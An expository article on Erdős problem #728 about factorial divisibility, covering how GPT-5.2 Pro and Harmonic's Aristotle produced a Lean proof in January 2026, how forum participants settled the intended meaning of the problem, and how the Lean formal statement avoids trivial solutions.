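# Formalizing the Erdős #728 proof in Lean with Harmonic's Aristotle

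## The problem, the tools and the events of January 2026

Erdős problem #728 is a question in number theory about when one product of factorials divides another. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), the Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand such questions, published it in 1975 with Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. The published wording allowed trivial answers, and nobody is known to have settled the question Erdős seems to have meant until January 2026. In that month GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sothanaphan (2025), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls it the first problem in the online Erdős collection that people regard as fully resolved by AI acting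 autonomously. (The title page gives the year as 2025, a slip for 2026.)

### The question

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For whole numbers a, b and n with a + b at least n, the problem concerns the condition

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

and asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when the condition holds. Take a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, so that the gap is 2. Then 7! 5! is 604,800 and 10! 2! is 7,257,600, and the first divides the second exactly 12 times. Now take a = 8 and b = 4. Neither n nor the gap has changed, but 8! 4! is 967,680 and the quotient comes out at 7.5, so the condition fails.

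The natural scale for the gap a + b − n is log n. In 1968 Erdős proved that under the stricter condition that a! b! divides n! alone, the gap is at most a constant times log n. Counting factors of 2 shows why. The number m! contains m − s(m) factors of 2, where s(m) is the number of 1s in m written in binary. If a! b! divides n!, then a − s(a) + b − s(b) is at most n − s(n), so the gap is at most s(a) + s(b) − s(n). Neither a nor b can be larger than n, so each has at most about log₂ n binary digits, and the gap is at most about 2 log₂ n.

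Problem #728 puts the extra factor k! on the right-hand side, which removes this bound. The new factor contributes k − s(k) factors of 2, and the k cancels the gap, leaving only the requirement that s(n) + s(k) be at most s(a) + s(b). This requirement sets no upper limit on k. It does explain the failed example, because 10 and 2 have three 1s in total in binary, while 8 and 4 have only two. The other primes impose their own conditions, and a proof has to satisfy all of them at once.

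The theorem that came out in January 2026 is this. For any constants 0 < C < C′ there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) that meet the divisibility condition and have

C log n < a + b − n < C′ log n.

The constants can be arbitrarily large. For example, C = 100 and C′ = 101 give a gap far outside what the 1968 condition permits.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom started the website Erdős Problems in 2023 to catalogue everything Erdős had asked. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counted 1,217 problems there around September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. Problem #728 has its own page on the site, with a statement and a discussion thread where most of the events below took place. An "open" label on the site is weak evidence that the problem is hard. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that some of the problems are thousands of times harder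 than others, and that mathematicians have paid little attention to many of the easy ones.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

GPT-5.2 Pro, which The Decoder described at the time as OpenAI's most capable model, writes mathematics as a person would, in sentences and formulas. Such an argument may be right, nearly right, or wrong in a way that takes an expert a day to find. Having the model look for its own mistakes is an easy safeguard, but translating the argument into Lean is safer. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes two frequent users of the Erdős site who feed ChatGPT's solutions back to it until it finds nothing more to correct, but also reports that language models still miss many errors and flag some that do not exist.

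Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Every step of a proof must be justified. Much of a typical proof consists of tactics, which are commands that search for steps or carry out calculations. Tactics are complicated programs that can have bugs, and the person or AI system choosing them can make mistakes. Lean therefore converts the result into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a short, fixed set of rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

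Instead of starting every proof from those rules, Lean users can draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems that covers a good part of modern mathematics. A large community of volunteers maintains it. Users have to build anything they need that Mathlib lacks. The proof of #728 uses Mathlib's factorial and Kummer's theorem, a nineteenth-century result on the powers of primes that divide binomial coefficients.

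Aristotle produces Lean code. For #728 its input was an informal argument and its output a complete formal proof.

Anyone who wants a theorem in Lean has two jobs to do, writing the statement and proving it, and the kernel checks only the second. With Mathlib loaded, one could write the small example above like this:

```lean
theorem small_case :
    Nat.factorial 7 * Nat.factorial 5 ∣ Nat.factorial 10 * Nat.factorial 2 :=
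  Dvd.intro 12 (by norm_num [Nat.factorial])
```

The formal statement is the line that ends in `:=`. The proof after it gives 12 as the quotient and uses the tactic `norm_num` to check the multiplication. An author who has no proof yet can write the keyword `sorry` in its place, and the file will still compile, with a warning.

If the author mistypes the 7 as an 8, the statement becomes false (the quotient would be 1.5), so no proof exists and the mistake comes to light as soon as someone tries to find one. If the 7 becomes a 6 instead, the statement is still true, with quotient 84. An automatic prover will supply the 84, the kernel will accept the proof, and the file will contain a correct theorem, but not the one the author intended. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who closely follows AI work on the Erdős problems, lists subtle errors like this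 in the statement as one way a Lean proof can turn out to be worthless. He thinks the risk is greater when an AI system has written the statement as well as the proof.

### From the first proof to the third

Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, announced the proofs of #728. He told the student newspaper Varsity that he took up Erdős problems in earnest in November 2025, after Harmonic had obtained a partial solution to one of them with Aristotle. By early December he had solved one without AI. He also worked online with Liam Price, a hobbyist with no advanced training in mathematics. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the two began by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the website, and an AI researcher later gave each of them a paid subscription.

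They had followed the same procedure once before #728. In December, ChatGPT-5.2 solved another problem from the site, Barreto gave the proof to Aristotle, and Aristotle formalized it in Lean. Barreto posted the result on Christmas Day. Another forum user soon found that the problem already had a solution in the literature, which checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed.

The fullest account of the days that followed is in an appendix to Sothanaphan's paper, which translates the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics. ChatGPT drafted much of the paper's text, and Sothanaphan states that he checked everything by hand. He refers readers to the forum thread for the raw record.

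On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced that he had a Lean proof from Aristotle, built on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was valid, but the website's wording of the problem was vague. Barreto's theorem settled one reading of it, and forum participants could not be sure that Erdős had meant that reading. They came to agree that the theorem was a partial result.

Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January and asked whether its argument could be strengthened to cover the version that the forum had by then identified as the real problem. The response was yes, with a new argument. Aristotle used this argument to produce a second formal proof on 6 January, which the forum accepted as a full resolution. The Decoder, in a shorter account, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved a "tightened version" of the problem on 4 January. The appendix is the better source here because it separates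 the two attempts and explains why the second was necessary.

Also on 6 January, Boris Alexeev, another participant in the thread, ran Aristotle again, this time on its own proof, to simplify it. The output, `Erdos728b.lean` in Alexeev's public collection of Lean proofs, is the version that Sothanaphan's paper explains. It is the third formal proof in the series, so its lemmas may differ from those of the proof that first settled the question.

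A forum user called KoishiChan then searched the literature for an earlier solution to #728 but did not find one, though KoishiChan had often found them for other problems that AI had supposedly solved. AI systems then solved two related problems, #729 on 10 January and #401 on 11 January, and participants noticed that modifications of the #728 argument would prove those too. On 11 January Carl Pomerance, who had published on divisors of the same binomial coefficients about a decade before, replied to an enquiry from the forum. He thought a similar result should follow from his earlier method and one lemma, which turned out to be identical to a lemma in the AI proof. He later wrote this up as a short note.

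### Who did what

Published accounts differ on how to divide the credit between Barreto and Price. Sothanaphan describes the combined system as "operated by Kevin Barreto" and thanks Barreto for producing the original proofs. According to the appendix, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro "again" on 5 January, which implies that he had also asked it the first time. Price is not named in the acknowledgements, but could be one of the three forum participants thanked there only by username.

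The press gives Price a larger role. Varsity opens by saying Barreto solved the problem but later credits "the pair" with the proof of #728. Castelvecchi writes that Price solved several Erdős problems with Barreto, without singling out #728, and Scientific American describes Barreto as Price's occasional collaborator.

These accounts are consistent if Barreto and Price shared a project and Barreto handled this problem, which seems the most likely reading. Price may still have suggested #728 or written some of the prompts for it. The evidence firmly establishes only that Barreto announced the first proof and asked the question that led to the second. Sothanaphan does not say who started the Aristotle run that ended on 6 January, but he describes Barreto as the operator, which suggests that Barreto did.

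### The dispute over autonomy

Around the time of the second proof, some people in the discussion believed that it drew on a human's mathematical observation. If they had been right, the result would still have been a theorem, but AI would not have found it autonomously. Their suspicion was reasonable because the first attempt had fallen short, forum members had discussed the problem publicly for a day, and a stronger argument had then appeared almost immediately.

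Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that he had given the model no such observation. Tao vouched that the result was autonomous, which Sothanaphan says helped settle the matter. The resolution rests mainly on Barreto's word about his own prompts, and nobody appears to have contested it afterwards.

In his posts on the milestone, Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", a slightly weaker description than "fully autonomous". He said it did so after some feedback on an initial attempt, and in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. According to Barreto, the feedback contained no step of the proof. It did specify which question GPT-5.2 Pro should answer, and forum members had worked out that question themselves.

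## Deciding which question Erdős meant

When Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro for a stronger argument on 5 January, forum members had only just agreed on what the problem was. They had little text to work from. *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)* (Erdős, Graham and colleagues, 1975) contains two sentences on it, near the end of its ten pages, among "a few random remarks" on the divisibility of binomial coefficients.

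### The passage in the 1975 paper

The two sentences suppose that a > εn, b > εn and a + b > n + c log n, and ask whether it can happen that

n! (a + b − n)! / (a! b!)

is an integer. They give no values for ε or c, and they leave open whether a single example would count. If it would, a = b = n = 1 answers the question for every c and every ε below 1, because log 1 is 0.

The sentences just before these are more helpful. Erdős and colleagues recall the 1968 bound for the case where a! b! divides n!, which they write as a + b < n + c log n. They add that the bound has the right order of magnitude, since for some smaller positive c there are infinitely many n for which a! b! divides n! with a + b = n + c log n. (A small example is 10! = 7! 6!, where the gap is 3.) They also say that such examples are common, since n! (n + c log n)! divides (2n)! for all n outside a set of density 0, meaning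 a set whose share of the numbers up to x shrinks to 0 as x grows. They leave out the proofs, which they describe as fairly simple.

They then pose what they call "one curious problem". The quotient n!/(a! b!) cannot be an integer once a + b exceeds n + c log n, but perhaps only the small primes prevent it. This suspicion is natural because the proof of the 1968 bound uses only powers of 2. They ask whether for every c there is a fixed bound P such that, for infinitely many n and perhaps for all large n, some a and b with a + b > n + c log n leave no prime above P in the denominator of n!/(a! b!). The Erdős Problems website lists this question as #729.

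Problem #728 follows immediately, introduced by the word "Also", and it looks like a second test of the same suspicion. If the gap is about c log n, the extra factor (a + b − n)! has no prime factor larger than about c log n, which is tiny next to n. Multiplying by it can then cancel small primes in the quotient's denominator but has no effect on larger ones. If the gap were n/2 instead, the extra factor would contain every prime up to n/2, and the question would no longer be connected to the rest of the paragraph. Erdős and colleagues do not state this link between the two questions, but it is a fairly strong inference from the placement of the sentences.

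### The website's version

Thomas Bloom had to turn passages like this into problems that others could work on. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls that curation crucial, because Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously or unclearly. Bloom's version of #728 appears in primereboot's *Problem #728*, a copy of the website's page that primereboot last checked on 16 January 2026. It takes C > 0 and ε > 0 to be "sufficiently small" and asks whether there are infinitely many a, b and n with a ≥ εn, b ≥ εn and a + b > n + C log n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!.

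Bloom's version differs from the 1975 wording in two important ways. It asks for infinitely many examples, so a = b = n = 1 is no longer enough, which is surely what Erdős and his coauthors wanted. It also requires both constants, ε and C, to be small. A small ε is sensible because a and b cannot both be much larger than n/2 when a + b is only slightly larger than n, so the question makes sense only for ε up to about 1/2. Nothing in the 1975 paper suggests that C should be small too. Problem #729 comes from the preceding sentence of that paper, and the website states it with an arbitrary constant C > 0, as primereboot's copy of the page shows.

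Both wordings have a more basic defect, in that they bound a, b and the gap from below and never from above.

### The trivial solutions

The simplest way to see what goes wrong is to measure how far b falls short of n. Write b = n − j. The gap is then a − j, and cancelling factorials gives

n! (a − j)! / (a! (n − j)!) = (n choose j) / (a choose j),

where (n choose j) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to pick j things out of n. The divisibility condition holds exactly when this quotient is a whole number. For j = 0 both binomial coefficients are 1, so the condition holds for b = n and any a whatever. By symmetry it also holds for a = n and any b.

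One example on the website is a = b = n. The gap is n, which exceeds C log n for all large n, and both lower bounds hold as long as ε is at most 1. The divisibility condition holds because both sides equal n! n!.

More generally, if a = n and b equals the gap k, both sides of the condition are n! k!. The bounds a, b ≥ εn exclude this family when the gap is logarithmic but allow it when the gap is a fixed fraction of n. For example, with ε = 1/10 and n = 1000, a gap of 21 is just above 3 log n, which is about 20.7, but b = 21 is far below εn = 100, so the example fails. With b = 100, it passes. Since the bounds rule out these obvious examples only for small gaps, they are useful evidence that the problem was written with small gaps in mind.

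The website also gives the example where b = n − 1 and a is any large divisor of n. This is the case j = 1, where the quotient is n/a. For n = 10, a = 5 and b = 9, the gap is 4 and the quotient is 2. "Large" means at least εn, so a = n/2 works for every even n if ε is at most 1/2.

Excluding b = n and b = n − 1 individually would not fix the problem. For b = n − 2 the quotient is n(n − 1)/(a(a − 1)), which equals 3 for infinitely many pairs (a, n), including (6, 10), (21, 36) and (77, 133). These solutions are slightly harder to find, but they are no more relevant to Erdős's question than those with b = n or b = n − 1.

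The last family has a and b larger than n. The website credits it to the team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. For a suitable whole number w, put

a = n + w + 1 and b = (n + w + 1)!/n! − 1.

By definition, b + 1 = a!/n!, so a! = n! (b + 1) and therefore a! b! = n! (b + 1)!. The gap is b + w + 1, so the other side of the condition is n! (b + w + 1)!, which is a multiple of n! (b + 1)!. With n = 3 and w = 1, a is 5, b is 19 and the gap is 21, and the quotient is 21!/20! = 21. The numbers grow quickly, and for n = 10 and w = 10, b is about 14 trillion. On the website, w must be at least as large as both C log n and εn, which is more than the algebra needs, since b alone makes the gap large enough.

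### Possible repairs

There are three candidate upper limits. The website's remarks give a, b ≤ n as what was "presumably" intended, but prefer a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n because a = b = n and b = n − 1 still satisfy the weaker condition. The third limit keeps the gap between a + b and n within a multiple of log n. It appears in *Erdős Problem 728*, a page of Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean. A note there describes the website's version as "simpler (trivial)" because it lacks this logarithmic limit.

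The table shows which examples remain valid after each repair when n is large and the lower bounds a, b ≥ εn still apply. In the last row, c is a small positive constant.

| Example | a, b ≤ n | a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n | C log n < gap < C′ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = n + w + 1, b = (n + w + 1)!/n! − 1 | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| a = b = n | survives | excluded | excluded |
| a = n, b between εn and n | survives | excluded | excluded |
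| b = n − 1, a a large divisor of n | survives | excluded | excluded |
| b = n/2, a = n/2 + c log n | survives | survives | survives if C < c < C′ |

The second and third repairs exclude the same families, but the window is the stronger condition. If b ≥ εn and the gap is k, then a = n + k − b is at most (1 − ε)n + k. When k is only a multiple of log n, this is the bound a ≤ (1 − ε)n with a negligible error, and the same argument bounds b. The upper bounds do not imply the window. With ε = 1/10, for example, a = b = 0.9n satisfies the upper bounds but has a gap of 0.8n.

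The window rules out trivial solutions only when combined with the lower bounds. Without them, a = n and b = k is a solution for any k between C log n and C′ log n. People often quote the January theorem without the lower bounds. The abstract of Sothanaphan's paper gives the divisibility condition and the window but not the sizes of a and b, so a statement copied from it into Lean would have a proof of a few lines. The construction itself is nontrivial, since it takes b = n/2 and a = n/2 + k, as far from a = n or b = n as possible within the window. However, Sothanaphan points out that the theorem as worded specifies only the size of k.

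### Small C or every C

The example in the last row of the table comes from the 1975 paper, and no upper limit rules it out. If n! times (n + c log n)! divides (2n)! for almost all n, it also divides (2n)! multiplied by any further factorial. Renaming 2n as n gives roughly b = n/2 and a = n/2 + c log n. Both are well away from 0 and from n, and a + b exceeds n by about c log n. So the answer to #728 is yes for sufficiently small C, by a result that Erdős and colleagues stated in the paragraph before the question.

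Pomerance (2026), in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, works out how far this easy range extends. Let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. For any fixed η below 1/log 4 (about 0.721), Pomerance proves that for all m outside a set of density 0, (m + k)! m! divides (2m)! for every k up to η log m, so the factor k! is not needed.

The constant comes from counting factors of 2, as in the proof of the 1968 bound. That count limits the gap to s(a) + s(b) − s(n), where s is the number of 1s in binary. Doubling a number only adds a 0 to the end of its binary form, so s(2m) = s(m), and the condition becomes k ≤ s(m + k). A number the size of m has about log₂ m binary digits, and typically about half of them are 1s, which gives about 0.72 log m. Even if all of them were 1s, k could not go much above 1.44 log m. Pomerance accordingly notes that 0.721 is the best constant for almost all m, and that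 a somewhat larger one would leave no examples at all.

Without the k!, then, triples of this shape easily achieve any C below 0.72 but cannot achieve C above about 1.44. For triples of any shape, the simple bound of 2 log₂ n, or about 2.89 log n, rules out C = 3. The factor k! can make a decisive difference only when C is large, so the large values are the ones worth asking about. This fits well with the 1975 text, where Erdős and colleagues write that n!/(a! b!) "cannot be an integer" for a + b > n + c log n. For that to be true, c has to be a constant beyond the threshold, and two sentences later they suppose a + b > n + c log n again.

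The letter c is weaker evidence than it looks, because one sentence of the same passage uses it for two different constants, first in the upper bound and then in the examples that nearly reach it. The c in #728 could be the second constant, which would support the website's "sufficiently small". But the authors would then be asking for something weaker than what they had just claimed to know, for no obvious reason.

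### What the forum decided

Sothanaphan's account doesn't give the exact statement of the theorem that Barreto announced on 4 January. The theorem most likely covered only small C, as the website's wording required. Apart from the upper limits, the final theorem adds only that C can be any positive number. Sothanaphan also reports that Barreto next asked whether the argument could be "upgraded", which suggests a stronger conclusion of the same kind.

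If so, the forum was right to call the first theorem partial, and even that was arguably generous. A proof for small C with a and b near n/2 would have correctly answered a question on the website, but the result would have been close to facts that Erdős and colleagues regarded as simple in 1975.

The second proof settled the version with a logarithmic window for every pair of constants 0 < C < C′. The website's summary of the result gives b = n/2 and a = n/2 + O(log n), where O(log n) is at most a constant times log n. With these values, the theorem meets all the proposed upper limits at once. For any ε below 1/2 and n large enough, a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, so they are also below n, and the gap is inside the window. The answer is therefore the same under the website's repair and Google DeepMind's.

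Tao writes that a reconstruction in the intended spirit was "only obtained in the last few months", which does not quite match Sothanaphan's account of a consensus that emerged after 4 January. Both accounts can be right if the work went in stages. People may have noticed the trivial solutions and the need for an upper limit during 2025, but left open the choice between small C and every C until a proof for one of them made people decide. Tao also offers the reconstruction as a reason why nobody had published a solution before, since few mathematicians will spend time on a question whose literal form has a one-line answer.

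### The objection that nobody can ask Erdős

Erdős is dead, and the only evidence of what he meant is a single paragraph he wrote with three other people. Sothanaphan's account doesn't mention anyone asking these coauthors about it. The four may never have settled on a precise meaning, since the question is a passing remark and anyone who had checked it carefully would have noticed the case a = b = n.

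The forum rejected the meaning for which it already had a proof and chose a harder one, which was proved only later. This is evidence against a more specific worry, that a group choosing the meaning of a vague question while a machine is producing proofs could drift towards whichever meaning the machine can prove.

Three pieces of evidence support the chosen reading. The lower bounds on a and b make sense only if the gap is much smaller than n, the authors already had the answer for small C, and the companion question opens with "To every c". Each of these could be an accident of hasty writing, but all three would have to be accidents for the reading to be wrong, and no rival reading explains any of them better.

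Two other questions one might draw from the passage go further than the theorem. One is whether suitable a and b exist for every large n, as Erdős and his coauthors wonder in parentheses about #729. The January theorem gives infinitely many n, all even. Sothanaphan later extends the argument to n = 2m for almost all m, which still allows exceptions and doesn't cover odd n.

The other question, which Sothanaphan's introduction presents as the problem, is how large the gap can be. It can be much larger than logarithmic. Tao observed that the same argument reaches gaps of exp(c√(log n)) for some small c > 0, and Pomerance proves the divisibility for almost all m and every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)). For m near 10¹⁰⁰, that expression is about 187,000, while log m is about 230. Pomerance can replace 0.8 by any number below √(log 2), about 0.833, but knows of no further improvement. In the other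 direction, if the divisibility holds for almost all m, then k must grow more slowly than every fixed positive power of m. The January theorem does not determine where the limit for almost all m lies between these bounds. But the 1975 paper asked a yes-or-no question about what is possible, and answering it does not require finding that limit.

According to the website, the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended", and Google DeepMind's page has the same sentence. Tao says that Erdős misformulated the problem. As of 16 January, the website had not replaced the question at the top of its page, so the question still allowed every trivial solution in the table. The warning about these solutions, the suggested repairs and the assessment quoted above were all in the remarks underneath.

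## Writing the chosen question in Lean

By 5 January 2026, the forum's question was whether, for every logarithmic window, there are a, b and n that satisfy the divisibility condition, with the gap in the window and neither a nor b a negligible fraction of n. A proof in Lean needs this question as a formal statement, and the kernel will accept a valid proof even if that statement misrepresents the question.

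Google DeepMind's collection contains a formal statement of #728. One reason for the collection, according to the introduction to Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, is that formalizing a conjecture can help to clarify what it means. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, count 7,559 formal statements there, 3,424 of them from the Erdős Problems website. The open ones end in `sorry`, and contributors keep long proofs in repositories of their own. With comments added, the statement of #728 on Google DeepMind's page is:

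```lean
theorem erdos_728 :
    True ↔ ∀ᶠ ε : ℝ in 𝓝[>] 0,          -- for all small enough ε > 0
      ∀ C > (0 : ℝ), ∀ C' > C,           -- and for every window
      ∃ a b n : ℕ,                       -- there are natural numbers with
        0 < n ∧                          -- n positive,
        ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b ∧          -- a and b above εn,
        Nat.factorial a * Nat.factorial b ∣
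          Nat.factorial n * Nat.factorial (a + b - n) ∧  -- the divisibility,
        a + b > n + C * Real.log n ∧     -- the gap above C log n
        a + b < n + C' * Real.log n      -- and below C' log n
```

### The clauses and a small example

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a triple must satisfy every clause after `∃ a b n`. The triple a = 7, b = 5, n = 10 does so for ε = 0.1, C = 0.5 and C′ = 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so the window runs from about 1.15 to 2.30 and contains the triple's gap of 2.

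| Clause | Meaning | For a = 7, b = 5, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| `0 < n` | n is not 0 | 0 < 10 |
| `ε * n < a`, `ε * n < b` | neither a nor b is a tiny fraction of n | 1 < 7 and 1 < 5 |
| divisibility | a! b! divides n! times the factorial of the gap | 604,800 divides 7,257,600 |
| `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` | the gap is above C log n | 12 > 11.15 |
| `a + b < n + C' * Real.log n` | the gap is below C′ log n | 12 < 12.30 |

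The same triple fails for the window from 1 to 2 because 12 is less than 12.30. Proving the theorem requires a triple for every window, including narrow ones and those around very large constants.

The comment below the Lean code on Google DeepMind's page says "C, C' > 0" but omits the condition that C′ must be larger than C. A literal translation would be `∀ C > 0, ∀ C' > 0`, which makes the theorem false, since with C = 2 and C′ = 1 no gap is above 2 log n and below log n. The kernel checks only the code, which correctly has `∀ C' > C`.

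### "For all sufficiently small ε"

The symbol ∀ᶠ is Mathlib's "eventually" quantifier, and `𝓝[>] 0` means that ε approaches 0 from above. Together they mean that, for some δ > 0, the rest of the statement holds for every ε between 0 and δ. The statement gives no value for δ.

A proof for ε = 1/4 is enough to prove the whole theorem. The variable ε appears only in the clauses `ε * n < a` and `ε * n < b`, and making it smaller weakens both, so a triple that works for ε = 1/4 also works for every smaller ε. The theorem could equivalently have opened with "There is an ε > 0 such that".

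The theorem in Sothanaphan's paper covers every ε below 1/2. The Lean statement is therefore slightly weaker than the result people usually quote, because the case ε = 0.4 doesn't follow from it without going back to the proof. Erdős and his coauthors gave no value for ε, so this hardly affects whether the statement answers their question.

The order of the quantifiers matters much more. In the Lean statement ε comes before C and C′, so the same ε must work for every window. If ∀ᶠ ε were moved to the right of C′, δ could depend on the window, and the trivial solution with a = n and b equal to the gap would prove the theorem. For the window from 1 to 2, n = 1000, a = 1000 and b = 10 work. The gap is 10, which lies between 6.9 and 13.8, and both sides of the divisibility condition are 1000! 10!. The requirement b > εn holds for every ε below 0.01, so δ = 0.01 completes the proof for this window.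 Every other window has a solution of the same kind, with a larger n if necessary. With the quantifiers in this order, the lower bounds on a and b would exclude only a = 0 and b = 0.

### The answer wrapper

The theorem begins with `True ↔`, where ↔ means "if and only if". A statement is equivalent to `True` exactly when it holds, so the prefix makes no mathematical difference. It comes from how the collection used to handle yes-or-no questions. A contributor wrote `answer(sorry)` for the unknown answer, and whoever solved the problem replaced `sorry` with `True` or `False` and proved the equivalence. The answer to #728 is yes, so the entry became `answer(True)`, which the documentation page displays as `True`.

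Lean allows any proposition inside the brackets, including the question itself, so a reader should check what is there. The statement "the question holds if and only if the question holds" has a one-word proof. Firsching and colleagues make the general point that Lean can check whether a proposed answer leads to a valid proof, but not whether the answer is meaningful.

The wrapper also has to be outside the quantifiers. Firsching and colleagues print #728 with the answer at the end, as `(∀ᶠ ε ...) ↔ answer(sorry)`. A Lean quantifier extends as far to the right as the brackets allow, so without the outer brackets the equivalence would fall inside `∃ a b n`. A solver would then only need to find, for each window, a triple for which "all the clauses hold" has the same truth value as the answer. If the answer were set to False, a = b = n = 0 would work for every window, and Lean would accept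 a proof that the answer to #728 is no.

Google DeepMind has since dropped the wrapper. New entries state the question directly and carry the tag `@[question]`, which marks them as questions that might have either answer. Firsching and colleagues attribute the change partly to such problems with the scope of quantifiers and partly to the needs of external proof checkers.

### Why one triple per window is enough

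The version on the website requires infinitely many triples, while the Lean statement requires only one for each window. The Lean statement is no weaker, because every window contains infinitely many smaller ones.

Take an ε for which the statement holds, and the window from C = 1 to C′ = 2. Inside it lie the windows from 1 to 1.5, from 1.5 to 1.75, from 1.75 to 1.875 and so on, no two of which overlap. The statement supplies a triple for each of them, with the same ε throughout. The ratio of the gap to log n is between 1 and 1.5 for one triple, between 1.5 and 1.75 for another, and so on. No two triples share a ratio, so they are all different, and all of them lie in the original window. (The ratio always makes sense. When n = 1, log n is 0, and the last two clauses would require a + b to be both above and below 1, so n is at least 2.)

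In every window, the values of n in these triples also grow without limit, although the statement doesn't explicitly require n to be large. For a given n, the last clause puts a + b below n + C′ log n, which leaves only finitely many pairs a and b. Infinitely many triples therefore need infinitely many different n.

This argument depends on the window having an upper end. If the gap only had to exceed C log n, a single value of n might work for every C, however large. The older version of the Lean statement had this weakness.

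### How the window limits a and b

The Lean statement has no explicit upper bound on a or b, although the website's remarks recommend a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n. As in the informal version, the lower bound on b and the upper end of the window imply a < (1 − ε)n + C′ log n, and by symmetry the same bound holds for b.

The extra term C′ log n does not matter once n is large. To obtain exactly a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n, we apply the Lean statement to 2ε, with ε < δ/2. This gives a < (1 − 2ε)n + C′ log n, which is at most (1 − ε)n once C′ log n ≤ εn. With ε = 0.1 and C′ = 10, this holds for every n ≥ 648. Since each window has triples with arbitrarily large n, the Lean statement implies the website's preferred repair for every small ε and every C.

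The extra term can cause trouble for small n. Take C = 1, C′ = 10 and a = b = n = 5. The gap is 5 and log 5 is about 1.61, so the gap lies inside the window from 1.61 to 16.1. Both sides of the divisibility condition equal 5! 5!, so it holds, and a and b are above εn for any ε below 1. If the Lean statement had fixed C = 1 and C′ = 10 instead of quantifying over them, this one trivial triple would have proved the theorem.

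Requiring the statement to hold for every window removes the problem. When a = b = n, the gap is n, so its ratio to log n is n/log n. For integers n ≥ 2, this ratio is smallest at n = 3, where it is about 2.73. So no solution with a = b = n exists for the window from 1 to 2, or for any other window with C′ below 2.7.

The solutions with a = n and b equal to the gap can have a somewhat lower ratio of gap to log n, because b can be much smaller than n. But b must be above εn, so the ratio is above 2.73ε. For ε = 0.1, this excludes them from every window with C′ below about 0.27.

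An ingenious prover might still try to use a different trivial solution in each window. Counting rules this out for the families in the website's remarks. Suppose b = n − j for some fixed j, as in the examples with b = n, b = n − 1 and b = n − 2. The upper bound on b then gives

εn < j + C′ log n,

which fails for all large n. With ε = 0.1, C′ = 10 and j = 0, it fails from n = 648 onwards. Each family thus provides only finitely many triples in a given window. The same is true of the family from the AlphaProof team, where a and b are both above n. Since the Lean statement implies that every window has infinitely many triples, a proof of it has to produce others. The argument cannot exclude a trivial family that nobody has thought of, but any such family would have to keep a and b away from both 0 and n as n grows.

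### Subtraction, logarithms and types

Lean gives a value to some expressions that have none on paper. This keeps definitions simple, but it means that a clause can hold for reasons its author never considered. Three of these conventions affect #728, and one can check them directly:

```lean
example : (3 + 4 - 10 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : Real.log 0 = 0 := Real.log_zero
example : (3 : ℝ) ∣ 1 := Dvd.intro (1 / 3) (by norm_num)
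```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 + 4 − 10 is 0 and its factorial is 1. The divisibility clause is therefore true for a = 3, b = 4 and n = 10, since 3! 4! = 144 divides 10!, whereas on paper it would involve the factorial of −3. This does not affect #728, because n is at least 1, so log n is not negative and the clause `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` ensures that a + b is greater than n. The subtraction then gives the ordinary result.

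Misplaced brackets would make the theorem trivial. Lean reads `a + b - n` as (a + b) − n, which is 2 when a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10. In `a + (b - n)`, the subtraction comes first and stops at 0, so the result is 7. With these brackets, whenever b is at most n, the divisibility clause would become "a! b! divides n! a!", which is always true because b! divides n!. Taking b = n/2 and a = n/2 plus any gap in the window would then prove the theorem without any number theory.

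On paper, log 0 is undefined, so nobody reading problem #728 would try n = 0. In Lean the case needs attention because Mathlib defines log 0 as 0. At n = 0 the last two clauses require a + b to be both greater than 0 and less than 0, which is impossible. The upper end of the window therefore already excludes n = 0, and the clause `0 < n` is redundant. If the upper end were dropped, only `0 < n` would exclude the case. Without either, a = b = 1 and n = 0 would be a solution for every ε and C, because the lower bounds on a and b both become 0 < 1, the gap a + b - n is 2, and 1! 1! divides 0! 2!. Any other positive a and b would also work, since (a + b)!/(a! b!) is a binomial coefficient and hence an integer.

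`Real.log` is the natural logarithm. A different base would multiply C and C′ by the same constant, so it would not affect a theorem about all C and C′.

Types need more care. In Lean every number belongs to a type, such as ℕ for natural numbers or ℝ for real numbers. The constants ε, C and C′ are real, while a, b and n are natural. Lean silently converts n and a to real numbers in `ε * n < a`, and makes similar conversions in the two window clauses. The divisibility clause has to stay in ℕ, because in ℝ every nonzero number divides every number. For example, 3 divides 1 with quotient 1/3. Converting the factorials to real numbers would therefore make the divisibility clause true for any a, b and n.

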